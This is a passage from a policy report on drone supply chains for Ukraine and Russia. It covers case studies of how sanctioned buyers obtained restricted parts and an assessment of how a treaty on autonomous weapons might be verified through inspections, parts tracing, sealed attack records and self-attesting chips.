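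Output might still have been higher without the restrictions. CSIS argues that they kept Ukrainian production well below its potential, but also says that Ukraine lacked the money to expand quickly. Snake Island reports that Ukrainian factories could build up to 10 million drones a year, more than twice what the government planned for 2025. Money may therefore have limited production at least as much as parts did. New companies kept entering the market even though components were expensive. OSW, a Polish research centre, counted 41 new Ukrainian drone companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024.

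### What Western sanctions cost Russia

Western governments have restricted a much wider range of exports to Russia since 2022. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, studied Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", which include chips, radio equipment and other items found in Russian weapons. In the first ten months of 2023, these imports were worth only about 10% less than before the sanctions.

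The quantity probably fell by more than the value, because Russia was paying higher prices. In 2025 the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies compared what Chinese exporters charged different customers for goods under Western export controls. Between 2021 and 2024 the price of these goods rose by 87% on average for Russian buyers and by 9% for buyers in other countries.

At prices 87% higher, a fixed budget buys just over half as many goods. Part of the increase might reflect a switch to better, more expensive models, and the average covers industrial goods as well as electronics, so the mark-up on a drone's chips could be quite different. Even so, the price increase is better evidence that controls raised Russia's costs than anything investigators have found in wreckage.

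The mark-up matters less when the weapon is cheap. If every part of a $500 FPV drone cost Russia 87% more, the drone would still cost less than $1,000. An army with a fixed budget could buy fewer, but Russia increased its spending, and its output rose. Sanctions may have kept Russian production below what it would otherwise have been, though nobody has shown by how much.

Sanctions have also concentrated Russia's purchases in China. Nearly 90% of the restricted technology Russia imports now comes from there, up from 80% a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Moscow Times. This leaves Western governments with less supply to cut off and China with more.

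### What Ukraine learned to make

Ukrainian companies have replaced many Chinese parts, usually with parts they assemble in Ukraine from imported materials. The table combines findings from Snake Island and DroneXL.

| Part | Ukrainian production | Price compared with the Chinese part | Still imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Over 85% of surveyed makers build them or buy them locally | Sometimes higher | Carbon fibre |
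| Flight controllers | Several makers since 2023–24 | Higher if the chips are not Chinese | Chips and most circuit boards |
| Motors | Mass production since December 2024; about 27% of demand by March 2026 | About double | Magnets, copper wire and winding machines |
| Thermal cameras | At least four makers by 2025 | About the same | Lenses and sensors |
| Battery packs | Local assembly since mid-2023 | About the same | Cells, some from South Korea and Taiwan |

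Motors took Ukraine the longest to produce domestically. No Ukrainian company made them in 2023. Motor-G began by paying Chinese manufacturers $10,000 for their know-how, and needed a year and a half of development before mass production. DroneXL gives prices of about $70 for a Chinese motor and $150 for Motor-G's. These seem too high for one small FPV motor, since some whole drones cost less than $500, so they may refer to a set of four or to a larger model. The ratio of roughly two to one is therefore more useful than the prices.

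Small drone parts can be hard to replace. FPV pilots rely on a chip that displays speed, battery level and other readings over the camera picture, and only Chinese factories make the standard one. Western companies sell alternatives, but they are more expensive and harder to fit. A power transistor that costs about $0.25 from a Chinese distributor costs around $1.25 from a Western one. An extra $1 or so per transistor would hardly matter on a large military drone, but it adds up across millions of cheap ones.

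Ukraine's own tax rules slowed the change. Since 2023 companies have been able to import finished drone components without paying value-added tax or customs duty, but they still owe value-added tax on materials such as motor magnets. This makes it cheaper to import a Chinese motor than the parts for a Ukrainian one. Militarnyi reports that parts makers also often lack the cash to keep stock, because government contracts do not allow advance payments.

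By March 2026 Ukraine could build a complete drone without importing any component from China, but its industry still could not do so cheaply in large numbers. Many of the replacement parts also contained Chinese materials. In August *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (CNA, 2026) reported that Ukraine had secured a European Union exemption to buy Chinese drone components.

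Estimates of Ukraine's remaining dependence on Chinese drone components differ widely. According to Snake Island, China's share of Ukraine's drone-component imports by value fell from nearly 90% in early 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025, and most of the rest came from suppliers in the EU. But in January 2026 Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the manufacturer TAF Drones, said that about 85% of the components in Ukrainian FPVs were still Chinese, according to DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026).

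One figure covers imports for all kinds of drone, while the other covers the contents of FPVs. The lower figure probably overstates Ukraine's independence from China, because European intermediaries have resold Chinese parts to Ukraine since early in the war. In Snake Island's own survey, 29 of the 30 manufacturers still imported something from China.

### How Russia replaced its suppliers

Russia has relied more on changing suppliers than on making parts itself. Russian companies replaced many of the foreign components in the Kh-69 missile, but only about 7% of the parts investigators recorded in Russian drones were made in Russia. The Economist, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that Shahed-type drones were once full of American microelectronics and that the newest ones contain mostly Chinese parts. Bondar's count of American-branded processors suggests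 this switch is incomplete.

A Ukrainian think tank found that Russia bought more than 3.3 million motors directly from a single company in Shenzhen in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media. That would be enough for about 825,000 four-motor drones.

Russian buyers have also acquired motor factories and production lines. Yakovenko told Ukrainian journalists that he was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese plant, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russians bought the plant. Babenko described another Chinese manufacturer that suddenly had spare motors because its big Russian customer had bought production lines and moved them to Russia. Both men were describing their competitors' deals, so they may have some details wrong. If the accounts are broadly right, a licence requirement for finished motors would do little to restrain the customer that moved production to Russia, although its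 factory would still need magnets.

### Could one dominant supplier squeeze both sides?

China has used its dominance of magnets, small motors and batteries as leverage, but not evenhandedly.

The most quoted evidence that China favours Russia is often misdated. Tollast writes that China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million in the first six months of 2024, 72 times as much as its shipments to Ukraine. But the footnote cites a New York Times article published on 30 September 2023. Deccan Herald's reprint of that article, *Ukraine's war of drones runs into an obstacle*, gives the period as January to June 2023 and puts shipments to Ukraine at just over $200,000. CSIS also dates the figures to 2023. Snake Island uses the same $14.5 million figure for the value of parts that Chinese companies sold in 2023 and 2024 to firms involved in drone production at Alabuga.

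Even with the right date, the comparison exaggerates Russia's advantage because it counts only direct sales. Ukraine got millions of dollars' worth of Chinese drones and components through European intermediaries in the same period. In October 2023 its prime minister said Ukraine was buying 60% of DJI's Mavic production.

Part of Russia's advantage was commercial, since its buyers could often bid higher and order larger batches. Chinese suppliers also considered Russia the politically safer customer. According to UNITED24 Media, Chinese companies sold at least $63 million of drone components directly to sanctioned Russian firms in 2023 and 2024. These sales suggest that Chinese officials either approved the trade or did not try very hard to stop it.

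The record is therefore a poor test of what China could do if it wanted to restrain both sides. If China stopped all exports of magnets, motors and battery cells to both countries, Motor-G would have to halt production when its magnets ran out, and so would the motor lines that moved to Russia. Tollast's interviewees expected a supply chain without China to take years to build. A full Chinese cut-off could probably cap drone production for at least part of that time, but no government has tried one, and China would lose sales to both armies.

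Partial restrictions have made a full restriction less effective. Ukrspecsystems, which makes reconnaissance drones in Kyiv, said in 2023 that it had almost stopped using Chinese components because China kept delaying deliveries. Competition has since made local parts cheaper. Isegoria's *"All-Ukrainian" FPV drones?*, a blog post, relays a Ukrainian specialist's chart in which the prices of locally made motors, frames and propellers fall by about half in two years. A government that wanted to cap drone numbers would do better to restrict the scarcest materials all at once than to tighten its rules every few months, as China has done, because each small shortage gives rival producers customers and time to grow.

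## Case evidence: how restricted parts reached sanctioned buyers

Much of the trade in drone parts is legal where the seller does business. Other sales break the rules, and court records, sanctions notices and traced components show how some of those rules failed. Autonomy was not the deciding issue in any of the six cases below, but a drone that chooses its own targets needs the same engines and chips.

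### The Alabuga drone plant

Russia's largest known Shahed factory, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, began with a purchase from Sahara Thunder, a company in Tehran. The US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Networks Facilitating Illicit Trade and UAV Transfers* (2024) describes Sahara Thunder as the main front company behind the Iranian defence ministry's secret drone sales. Hayes and Conflict Armament Research (CAR) cite leaked emails from February 2023 about several agreements to supply the plant with components and metals. Russia paid partly in gold, through an intermediary in the United Arab Emirates.

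United Nations restrictions on missile-related trade with Iran were in force until October 2023 and should have prevented the deal between Iran and Russia. But a licence rule works only if officials are willing to refuse a sale, and both governments wanted this one. Russia could also veto any punishment in the Security Council.

The details became public because a hacking group released 10 gigabytes of Sahara Thunder's files in early 2024, as The Spokesman-Review reports. *Airborne Axis* (2025), an investigation by the Washington research group C4ADS, later used the files to reconstruct the deal.

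The United States sanctioned the Alabuga procurement network in February 2024 (US Treasury, *On Second Anniversary of Russia’s Further Invasion of Ukraine*, 2024) and Sahara Thunder that April. Bloomberg's *US Sanctions Iran-Linked Ships, Firms, People Over Drone Program* (2024) reports that the Treasury valued the factory contract at $1.75 billion. After the sanctions, Iran set up new companies to keep supplying Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s drone pipeline* (2026).

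The sanctions came too late to stop the most important transfer, because Alabuga was already building Shaheds and Russia had the drawings, software and production methods. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* traces the plant's move from Iranian kits to domestic production with Chinese supplies. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that Moscow wanted to stop having to negotiate with Tehran, and that Sahara Thunder had complained of missed payments. Sanctions on a seller achieve little when the buyer is already trying to do without it. CSIS (2026) estimated that about 15% of the facilities in the Alabuga economic zone were probably making drones by March 2026.

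### Two Russian companies that kept importing

KB Navis makes the SN-99, a satellite-navigation unit that CAR found in several types of Russian missile. The company used to buy navigation equipment from a European subsidiary. Commercial trade records show that its European purchases stopped immediately after the invasion in February 2022, while its trade with a company in China grew sharply. China and Hong Kong had already supplied a significant share of its imports, so KB Navis did not have to build a supply network from scratch.

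The European controls stopped European sales but could not stop the Chinese company that took over the business. The EU did not sanction KB Navis by name until November 2024, more than two and a half years after the European purchases ended, so that listing probably had little direct trade left to stop. CAR's regional breakdown gives percentages, not quantities, so it does not show whether KB Navis ended up with fewer imported parts overall.

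JSC Morion is a more straightforward case of sanctions failing. It makes oscillators, which keep time in electronic circuits, and CAR has found them in Russian drones and in missiles such as the Iskander. Morion was known to supply Russia's missile, rocket and aerospace industry, having won 395 contracts with it before 2022. Yet the United States sanctioned Morion only in October 2024, and the EU only in February 2025.

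Trade data show that Morion kept importing after both sets of sanctions. Companies in Europe, North America and Asia sent goods to a firm in China, which shipped them on to Russia. When Hayes and CAR published their report in September 2025, the United States had sanctioned this intermediary but the EU had not. A European exporter that checked only the EU's list would therefore not have found the intermediary on it.

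Differences between countries' export control lists helped Iraq buy chemical precursors in the 1980s, and exporting countries formed the Australia Group in response. Western governments could close the gap in Morion's case much more easily, by adding one company to the EU's list. The benefit might not last, because Morion could find another intermediary, but each change would take some time and money.

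### European parts in North Korean missiles

North Korea is a harder test of prevention than Russia. It has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006, and CAR has found no evidence that it makes its own chips for weapons. Yet when investigators examined a North Korean ballistic missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv in January 2024, they identified more than 290 components, all of them foreign. They have since documented other missiles that North Korea built as recently as 2024.

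CAR traced two electronic components from these missiles' navigation systems to a manufacturer in the EU, which had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, one in December 2017 and the other in April 2021. The records list three Chinese wholesalers as customers. Nobody has shown publicly how the parts then reached North Korea.

One wholesaler's background should have worried a careful seller. It had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and North Korea's then leader, Kim Jong-il, had reportedly visited it in the mid-2000s. Both connections began years before the first sale. A second wholesaler was linked to parts from missiles that CAR examined in March and September 2024, so a warning after the first trace could have identified a customer worth investigating. CAR has not named the companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether any government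 has acted against them.

Export controls failed after the first sale, as they did with Islamic State's bomb parts, because the ban on supplying North Korea depended on how companies further down the supply chain behaved.

### Hezbollah's buyer in Europe

Armed groups buy less than states do, but they can still buy hundreds of drones' worth of parts. The clearest court case concerns Fadel Z., a Lebanese man who bought parts for Hezbollah, first from Barcelona and then from Germany. (German privacy rules keep the surname out of official statements.)

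According to the German Federal Public Prosecutor's Office's *Indictment Filed Against a Suspected Member of the Foreign Terrorist Organisation* (2025), the accused acquired nearly €1.4 million of goods from companies in Europe, China and the United States, including more than 2,000 petrol and electric engines, over 600 propellers and almost 11 tonnes of epoxy resin. Prosecutors charged him with 47 export violations under the part of the EU's dual-use regulation that requires a licence for listed goods, so in their view at least some of the purchases were already on the control list.

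Fadel Z. often bought through front companies, so a longer list would not have solved the problem. The licence requirement applied when the goods left for Lebanon, and by then the person responsible for applying for the licence was working for Hezbollah.

ABC News' *Spain and Germany arrest 4 people for supplying Hezbollah with parts* reports that Spanish police eventually noticed companies run by Lebanese nationals buying large quantities of drone materials. End-use controls are supposed to catch suspicious purchases like these, but police in Spain and Germany made their arrests only in July 2024, almost two years after the buying began. Three months later, a drone with one of the engines hit a retirement home near Tel Aviv, though nobody was hurt.

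In March 2026 a court in Celle convicted Fadel Z. of belonging to a terrorist organisation and complicity in attempted murder, among other offences. The Times of Israel's *Germany jails Lebanese-born man for supplying Hezbollah with drone equipment* (2026) gives the sentence as six years and four months, while Ynet News' *Germany* gives six and a half years. The court valued the exports at €500,000 and found that they included material for more than 300 explosive drones, which works out to less than €1,700 a drone.

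Prosecutors said Hezbollah had more than 10,000 drones in June 2024. Material for 300 drones would account for about 3% of that total. The conviction removed a useful buyer, but Hezbollah clearly had other sources.

### The Houthis' containers

The Houthis, who control north-western Yemen, now import weapons-making machinery as well as parts. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* draws on a database of almost 140 seizures of goods bound for the group. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80% of the seized items were materials for making arms rather than complete weapons.

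In 2023 officials seized a shipment of drone parts at Aden, a port controlled by Yemen's recognised government. Businessmen whose own goods were caught up in the raid said a front company had ordered the parts from several Chinese manufacturers and shipped them under a false description. A United Nations arms embargo prohibited supplies to the Houthis, but the parts looked like ordinary commercial goods and reached Yemen before anyone stopped them. In June 2024 the United States sanctioned a Houthi procurement agent, Ali al-Wazir, and his businesses in China.

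Between July and October 2025, Aden's security services intercepted dozens of larger shipments, including one with 44 containers. The cargoes included drones, drone components, precision lathes and equipment for making circuit boards.

The containers had been heading for the Houthi-controlled port of Hodeidah, but shippers rerouted them to Aden after Israel struck Hodeidah and the United States designated the Houthis a terrorist organisation. The designation did not stop the group from ordering goods, but it helped divert the shipments to a port where its enemies could inspect them.

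The Houthis still depend on Iran for missile motors and guidance systems, but much less for electronics. CAR examined 800 components from intercepted weapons and found that only 5% came from Iran, with the rest from 16 other countries and territories, according to The National (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that some of the electronics were less than two years old. An embargo that concentrates on ships from Iran will therefore miss many of the parts, even when the weapon's design is Iranian.

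### Should distributors answer for their customers?

Most of the intermediaries that CAR has traced are local distributors and online retailers trying to make a profit, with no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean governments. But many traces, covering hundreds of supply chains and parts from different manufacturers, have led back to a few large distributors.

A single sale through one of these chains can supply parts for more than one war. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese-made component in a Shahed drone in Ukraine. UN investigators had found the same model of component in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019, and the manufacturer confirmed that the components came from one production batch. The manufacturer had sent the batch to a Hong Kong company in 2017, with a Chinese electronics firm as the supposed end user.

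If a few distributors handle so many of the parts, they may be a chokepoint for electronics in a way that no single manufacturer is. They are also easier to supervise than thousands of small resellers. Because a distributor sells many brands, it can notice when one customer buys processors, navigation receivers and motor controllers together, while each manufacturer sees only sales of its own part. Such a purchase is close to the critical combination Alwardt wanted governments to look for.

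Large distributors may appear in many traces simply because they sell a large share of the world's chips. They would do so even if they screened their customers better than smaller rivals did. To tell which distributors are careless, investigators would need to compare each company's share of the traced parts with its share of ordinary sales.

Distributors also have limited knowledge of final use, since their customers in East Asia are often other distributors. Suspicious orders are harder to spot because they are small. At about 100 components per Shahed-type drone, 300 drones would take roughly 30,000 components, worth $150,000 if they cost $5 each on average. Arrow Electronics, an American distributor with sales of $28 billion in 2024, sells that much in about three minutes.

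On 8 October 2025 the US Commerce Department put Arrow's Chinese and Hong Kong units on its Entity List. American exports to listed companies require a licence, which is usually refused. According to Arab News, the department said the units had facilitated purchases of American components found in drones used by Iranian-backed groups, including the Houthis. Within two weeks, Arrow announced that the government was reversing the decision, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Bloomberg's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025) quotes the company's position that its units had fully complied with American rules.

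The reversal suggests that cutting off a major distributor is a difficult penalty to sustain, because the company's lawful customers also lose their supply. If a government is reluctant to impose the penalty, the threat of it may not change companies' behaviour much. The reversal does not prove that the units had done nothing wrong.

It seems fair to hold distributors responsible for what they can find out about their direct customers, but not for every later use of a chip. A distributor can check a wholesaler's owners and known business partners, keep a record of the sale, and stop supplying a customer after investigators trace its purchases to a weapon. The North Korean case suggests even a modest background check could have raised questions. Manufacturers could help by telling distributors which orders make no technical sense.

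These duties would make weapons easier to trace, would probably raise the cost of buying parts for them, and might delay some purchases. They would do less to limit the number of weapons, because a buyer could turn to smaller sellers or Chinese brands, and the duties would hardly affect engines and propellers. Hezbollah's buyer and the Houthis' front company bought much of what they needed without going through the large chip distributors.

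### How many purchases succeed?

These cases cannot show how often controls succeed, because they include only detected failures. A supplier that turns away a suspicious customer may never tell anyone, and a buyer who is never caught does not appear in court files. The evidence also comes disproportionately from places where manufacturers share their records, courts publish charges or hackers break in, and it includes little about sales made entirely within China.

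The scale of even a well-documented case can be uncertain. Prosecutors attributed €1.4 million of purchases to Fadel Z., but the court put his exports at €500,000. Some of the difference may be goods he bought but never shipped.

One seizure of weapons bound for the Houthis gives a rare hint of how much gets through. In June 2025 Yemeni forces captured a boat carrying an estimated 750 tons of weapons, components and chemicals, including more than 100 drone engines. Officials, citing the crew, said the boat had made the same trip 12 times in the previous 18 months. If every trip carried weapons, the authorities caught one of the boat's 13 shipments.

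The Century Foundation also reports that the Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, while their opponents have captured only five motors for such missiles on the way to Yemen. Even if the Houthis had fired only 200, five motors would be a small fraction of what they received, although some of the early missiles came from Yemen's pre-war stocks. Both figures describe smuggling past naval patrols by a group with a state sponsor, so they are not a basis for estimating how often a chip distributor in Hong Kong sells to a sanctioned buyer.

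## Verification: what inspectors could and could not check

A country that keeps an arms agreement can lose a war to one that cheats, so most governments want a way to check on each other before they accept limits. Arms-control specialists call this verification. An agreement on autonomous drones might require inspectors to check how many drones or parts a country makes, where the parts go, and whether a drone can attack without an operator. Each of these checks needs its own evidence. For example, inspectors could count every drone that leaves a factory without learning whether any of them can choose a target.

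| What to verify | What would settle it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| How many drones or parts a country makes | A count at every factory that matches its purchases of parts | Workshops that nobody declared |
| Where the parts go | Sales records that lead to the final user, and a visit to confirm that the parts are there | Resale off the books, front companies, parts without markings |
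| Whether a drone can attack without an operator | Before an attack, probably nothing; afterwards, a genuine record of a person's command | New software, or an attack that the army never recorded |

### Counting what factories make

Nuclear inspectors have the most experience with counting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. International inspectors then take measurements to check these declarations.

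Drone factories could declare their production, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the factories' purchases. Suppose a factory declares 10,000 four-motor drones but has bought 48,000 motors. The extra 8,000 motors might be spares and rejects, or they might be in 2,000 undeclared drones. To hide production, a factory would have to falsify its purchase records as well as its output figures, and its suppliers would have their own records of the sales.

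Inspections work only at sites that inspectors know about. Baker recounts that the early nuclear system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then made it easier for inspectors to investigate undeclared sites, which they often do after a tip from an intelligence agency, and the strengthened system has had no known major failure. But a small drone workshop would be harder to find than a secret nuclear programme, because it needs little more than workbenches and regular deliveries rather than rare materials and specialised plants.

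Random visits are one way to look for hidden production. Suppose a country has 1,000 drone workshops and inspectors visit 50 a year. If one workshop hides an illegal production line, the inspectors have a 5% chance of finding it each year. If ten workshops each hide a line, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.95^10, or 60%, so the inspectors have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. The OPCW inspects chemical sites at a similar rate.

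Inspecting a new sample of workshops every year would improve the odds. If the ten lines stayed where they were, inspectors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one within five years, though any single line would still have a 77% chance of escaping detection over that period. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten in the first year, inspectors would need to visit about 205 workshops.

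Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if inspectors recognise every illegal line they visit and have a complete list of workshops. If inspectors overlooked half of the illegal lines they visited, their chance of finding at least one of the ten in a year would fall from 40% to 22%. Random sampling would also never pick a workshop that is missing from the list.

Large plants are easier to monitor than small workshops. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, each side stationed inspectors at the gate of a missile plant in the other's country. Inspectors could do the same at a plant like Alabuga, but not at 1,000 workshops.

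### Following the parts

Small diversions are hard to notice in a large trade. If companies traded 100 million small motors a year, a hypothetical figure, and each drone needed four, diverting 1% of the motors would supply 250,000 drones. That is about four weeks' use at Ukraine's March 2026 rate. Sellers lose, return and scrap some of their stock, and if these ordinary discrepancies came to 1% of sales, they could hide the entire diversion.

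Serial numbers would help, and manufacturers could shorten the register by numbering batches instead of individual motors. For 100 million motors a year, batches of 10,000 would require only 10,000 entries. Once every lawful manufacturer marked its motors, a crate of unmarked ones would look suspicious. A smuggler who ground off the numbers would hide the seller but give customs officers a reason to stop the shipment. The system would miss motors sold before the rule began and motors from countries that did not take part.

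Distributor audits could find some diversions before anyone used the parts in a weapon. An auditor would compare a distributor's purchases with its sales and stock, then visit some of its customers to see whether they still had the goods. However, unaudited companies could still supply the parts. If the audited companies handled 90% of the hypothetical motor trade, the remaining 10% would be 10 million motors, ten times as many as the diversion requires. A customer could also resell the parts after the auditor had left.

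Investigators can trace components from a wrecked weapon back through their sellers, and this has identified intermediaries that no licensing officer noticed. But a country at peace could stockpile drones without leaving any wreckage to examine. Tracing is therefore more useful for enforcing sanctions during a war than for checking a limit on stockpiles.

All these tools could help investigators trace suppliers and would probably raise smugglers' costs. They could support a cap on drone numbers only if China let inspectors examine its manufacturers' and distributors' records, because so much of the trade begins there.

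### Looking for autonomy inside a drone

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, recount this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They point out that experts can independently check such a physical measurement, and that AI has no equivalent. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

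An autonomous drone can have the same shape, weight and chips as one that waits for a pilot's command. Inspectors could ask to read its software, but this might expose the weapon's weaknesses to an enemy, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. The owner could also install different software as soon as the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth note that an army could update many weapons this way far more easily than it could build more missiles.

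Cryptography might reduce the risk to military secrets by letting an owner prove which program a computer had run without revealing the program. Such proofs can currently be slow to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which proving a single output from a language model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on a data-centre chip. The image-recognition model in a drone is far smaller, so speed may not be the main obstacle. The larger problem is that the owner could later install a different program, which the proof would not cover.

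The software that chooses the target may not be on the drone. Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the parts that find, confirm and strike the target may change from one attack to the next. It may then be impossible to say in advance which combination counts as an autonomous weapon. Inspectors who found nothing suspicious on a drone would still need to examine the computers it could connect to.

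A ban on all small armed drones, including piloted ones, would be easier to check, and Scharre and Lamberth offer it as an alternative. Cold War treaties similarly limited or banned whole classes of missile, because inspectors could see a missile more easily than they could tell whether it was nuclear-armed. But armies are very unlikely to give up piloted drones, and soldiers could still arm civilian drones just before launch.

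### Checking attacks afterwards

An army that cannot prove its drones lack an autonomous mode might still be able to prove that a person ordered a particular attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose a treaty that would require human control of each attack and make armies keep the evidence. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that favours banning autonomous weapons. Their scheme works as follows:

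1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A computer calculates a "hash" of this record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the data. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A device at the station stores the code and the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
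4. A second glass box, on the weapon, records when it fired and stores the code that the station transmits. The command must have come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, while the army keeps the records themselves.
6. If the organisation later asks about an attack, the army hands over the record. The inspectors calculate its hash again, and a match shows that nobody has changed the record since the attack.

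*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests waiting until the information is no longer useful to an enemy, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. The organisation could investigate attacks chosen at random or ones that looked suspicious. Warning signs would include a reaction that seemed too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

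Random checks would be very effective against an army that submitted all its records. If a hypothetical army recorded 1 million attacks a year and 1% lacked a genuine human command, inspectors who examined 500 records would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one violation, provided they could recognise it. An army that wanted to cheat would therefore leave out the illegal attacks. The organisation would need a wreck, a witness or a video to show that an attack had no matching code. It would then have to establish whose drone it was, which could be difficult if both armies used many of the same commercial parts.

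Even a genuine record would not prove that an operator had exercised judgment. An operator who approved every target a computer suggested, several times a minute, could leave a flawless set of records. Gubrud and Altmann partly anticipate this problem. They want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and controls that require an unmistakable action before each attack. Inspectors would still have to infer from a recording whether the operator had thought about the decision.

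The scheme suits large, reusable drones better than the cheap ones armies now use in huge numbers. The 2013 version requires armies to register every remotely operated weapon and inspectors to check its glass box periodically, but Ukraine uses about 270,000 drones a month. Altmann expects the added cost to be negligible relative to the weapon's price. That may be true of a drone worth millions of dollars, but a $50 device would add 10% to the price of a $500 FPV drone.

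A one-way attack drone destroys its glass box when it strikes. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station immediately beforehand, so that the station can store both codes, but jamming often cuts the link at that point. A treaty could instead treat the operator's choice of target as the attack command, since the station would record it before losing contact. However, the record would not show whether the drone hit that target. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to devise rules for self-destroying weapons and to study systematically how armies might cheat.

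The Geneva talks have considered much weaker checks. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS did not provide for international inspections and left states to investigate incidents themselves. A later draft, which the ICRC discussed in August 2026, required the operation of autonomous weapons to be traceable. Retained records could help meet that requirement. Governments have time to add a stronger provision, because the November conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments have not decided whether the instrument will be binding.

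Armies could begin keeping sealed records before then. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes and confirm that a recording was authentic when asked. This could help a government refute a false accusation, but it would not restrain one that had no interest in proving its good conduct.

### Self-attesting chips

Another proposal would build the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip with a second, "guarantee" processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would produce verifiable statements about how the owner was using the chip, such as how much computing a training run had used. A stricter version could also block some uses, for example by allowing only approved programs or shutting the chip down unless a trusted authority regularly renewed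 its licence. The study, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, is mainly about data centres.

A government might use such chips to show that its drones needed a human decision before attacking. Aarne and Petrie call the extension to military systems such as drones "still quite speculative". Engineers would have to translate the treaty's rule into a condition a processor could test. They would also have to make the chip hard for the owner to replace with an unrestricted one when war broke out, and let a rival confirm this without learning too much about the rest of the drone. If the chip could only report on its use and not restrict it, the owner could stop the reports at any moment.

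A rule against malicious use would be hard to translate into checks that a chip could perform. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with a result, which the chip cannot reliably detect. A program that finds a lorry in a video might help a delivery drone land or an attack drone strike. To tell these uses apart, the chip would need trustworthy information about any weapon on the drone and any command from its operator.

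Cheap chips are an even bigger difficulty. The proposal covers only the most powerful AI chips, and Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics processors. They accept that some people would still have small amounts of unmonitored computing power. That compromise is reasonable for controlling the largest AI models, which need thousands of advanced chips, but a drone needs only one modest computer. Baker's similar proposal for monitoring AI development also works only if people can't use ordinary chips to get around the rules.

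Inspectors could check new chips fairly efficiently. Aarne and Petrie calculate that thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 chips would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. But such tests would not cover the tens of millions of Raspberry Pi boards and similar computers that people already own. Even if every chipmaker adopted the new design tomorrow, an army could still fit old boards to 100,000 drones. The proposal might eventually help with expensive drones that need an advanced chip, especially if two rivals both wanted to reassure each other. It is unlikely to prevent cheap autonomous drones or cap their number in the near future.

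### How much cheating would matter

Supporters of arms control often reply that verification does not have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the US Senate in 1988 that effective verification meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann apply similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. They argue that national intelligence should reveal any violation large enough to pose a serious strategic threat, and that inspections and attack records would help deter smaller ones.

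Gubrud and Altmann argued in a 2013 paper that effective autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a government would struggle to hide. This reason for confidence is less convincing now, because Russia seems to have developed the V2U partly by using it in combat, and programmers can start with a public image-recognition model instead of building one in a large secret project.

The reply also depends on knowing what quantity is significant. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, as significant. Drones have no agreed equivalent, and plausible thresholds differ enormously. The table compares three of them with the hypothetical trade of 100 million motors.

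| Undeclared drones | Real-world comparison | Share of the motor trade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Slightly fewer than Ukraine used against Russian air bases in June 2025 | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 | About one day of Ukraine's drone use in March 2026 | 0.04% |
| 250,000 | About four weeks of that use | 1% |

A hundred drones can matter a great deal if they arrive by surprise. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian bases with 117 small drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft. No system of trade records could reliably reveal the purchase of the 468 motors needed for such a raid. Yet 10,000 extra drones would last Ukraine's army only about a day, so a threshold suited to the front line would be far too high for protecting airfields.

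A government could convert its lawful piloted drones into autonomous weapons by installing new software, so it might not need to hide any drones. To limit this risk in advance, a treaty would have to cap piloted drones as well. Retained records could expose the conversion only after attacks had begun.

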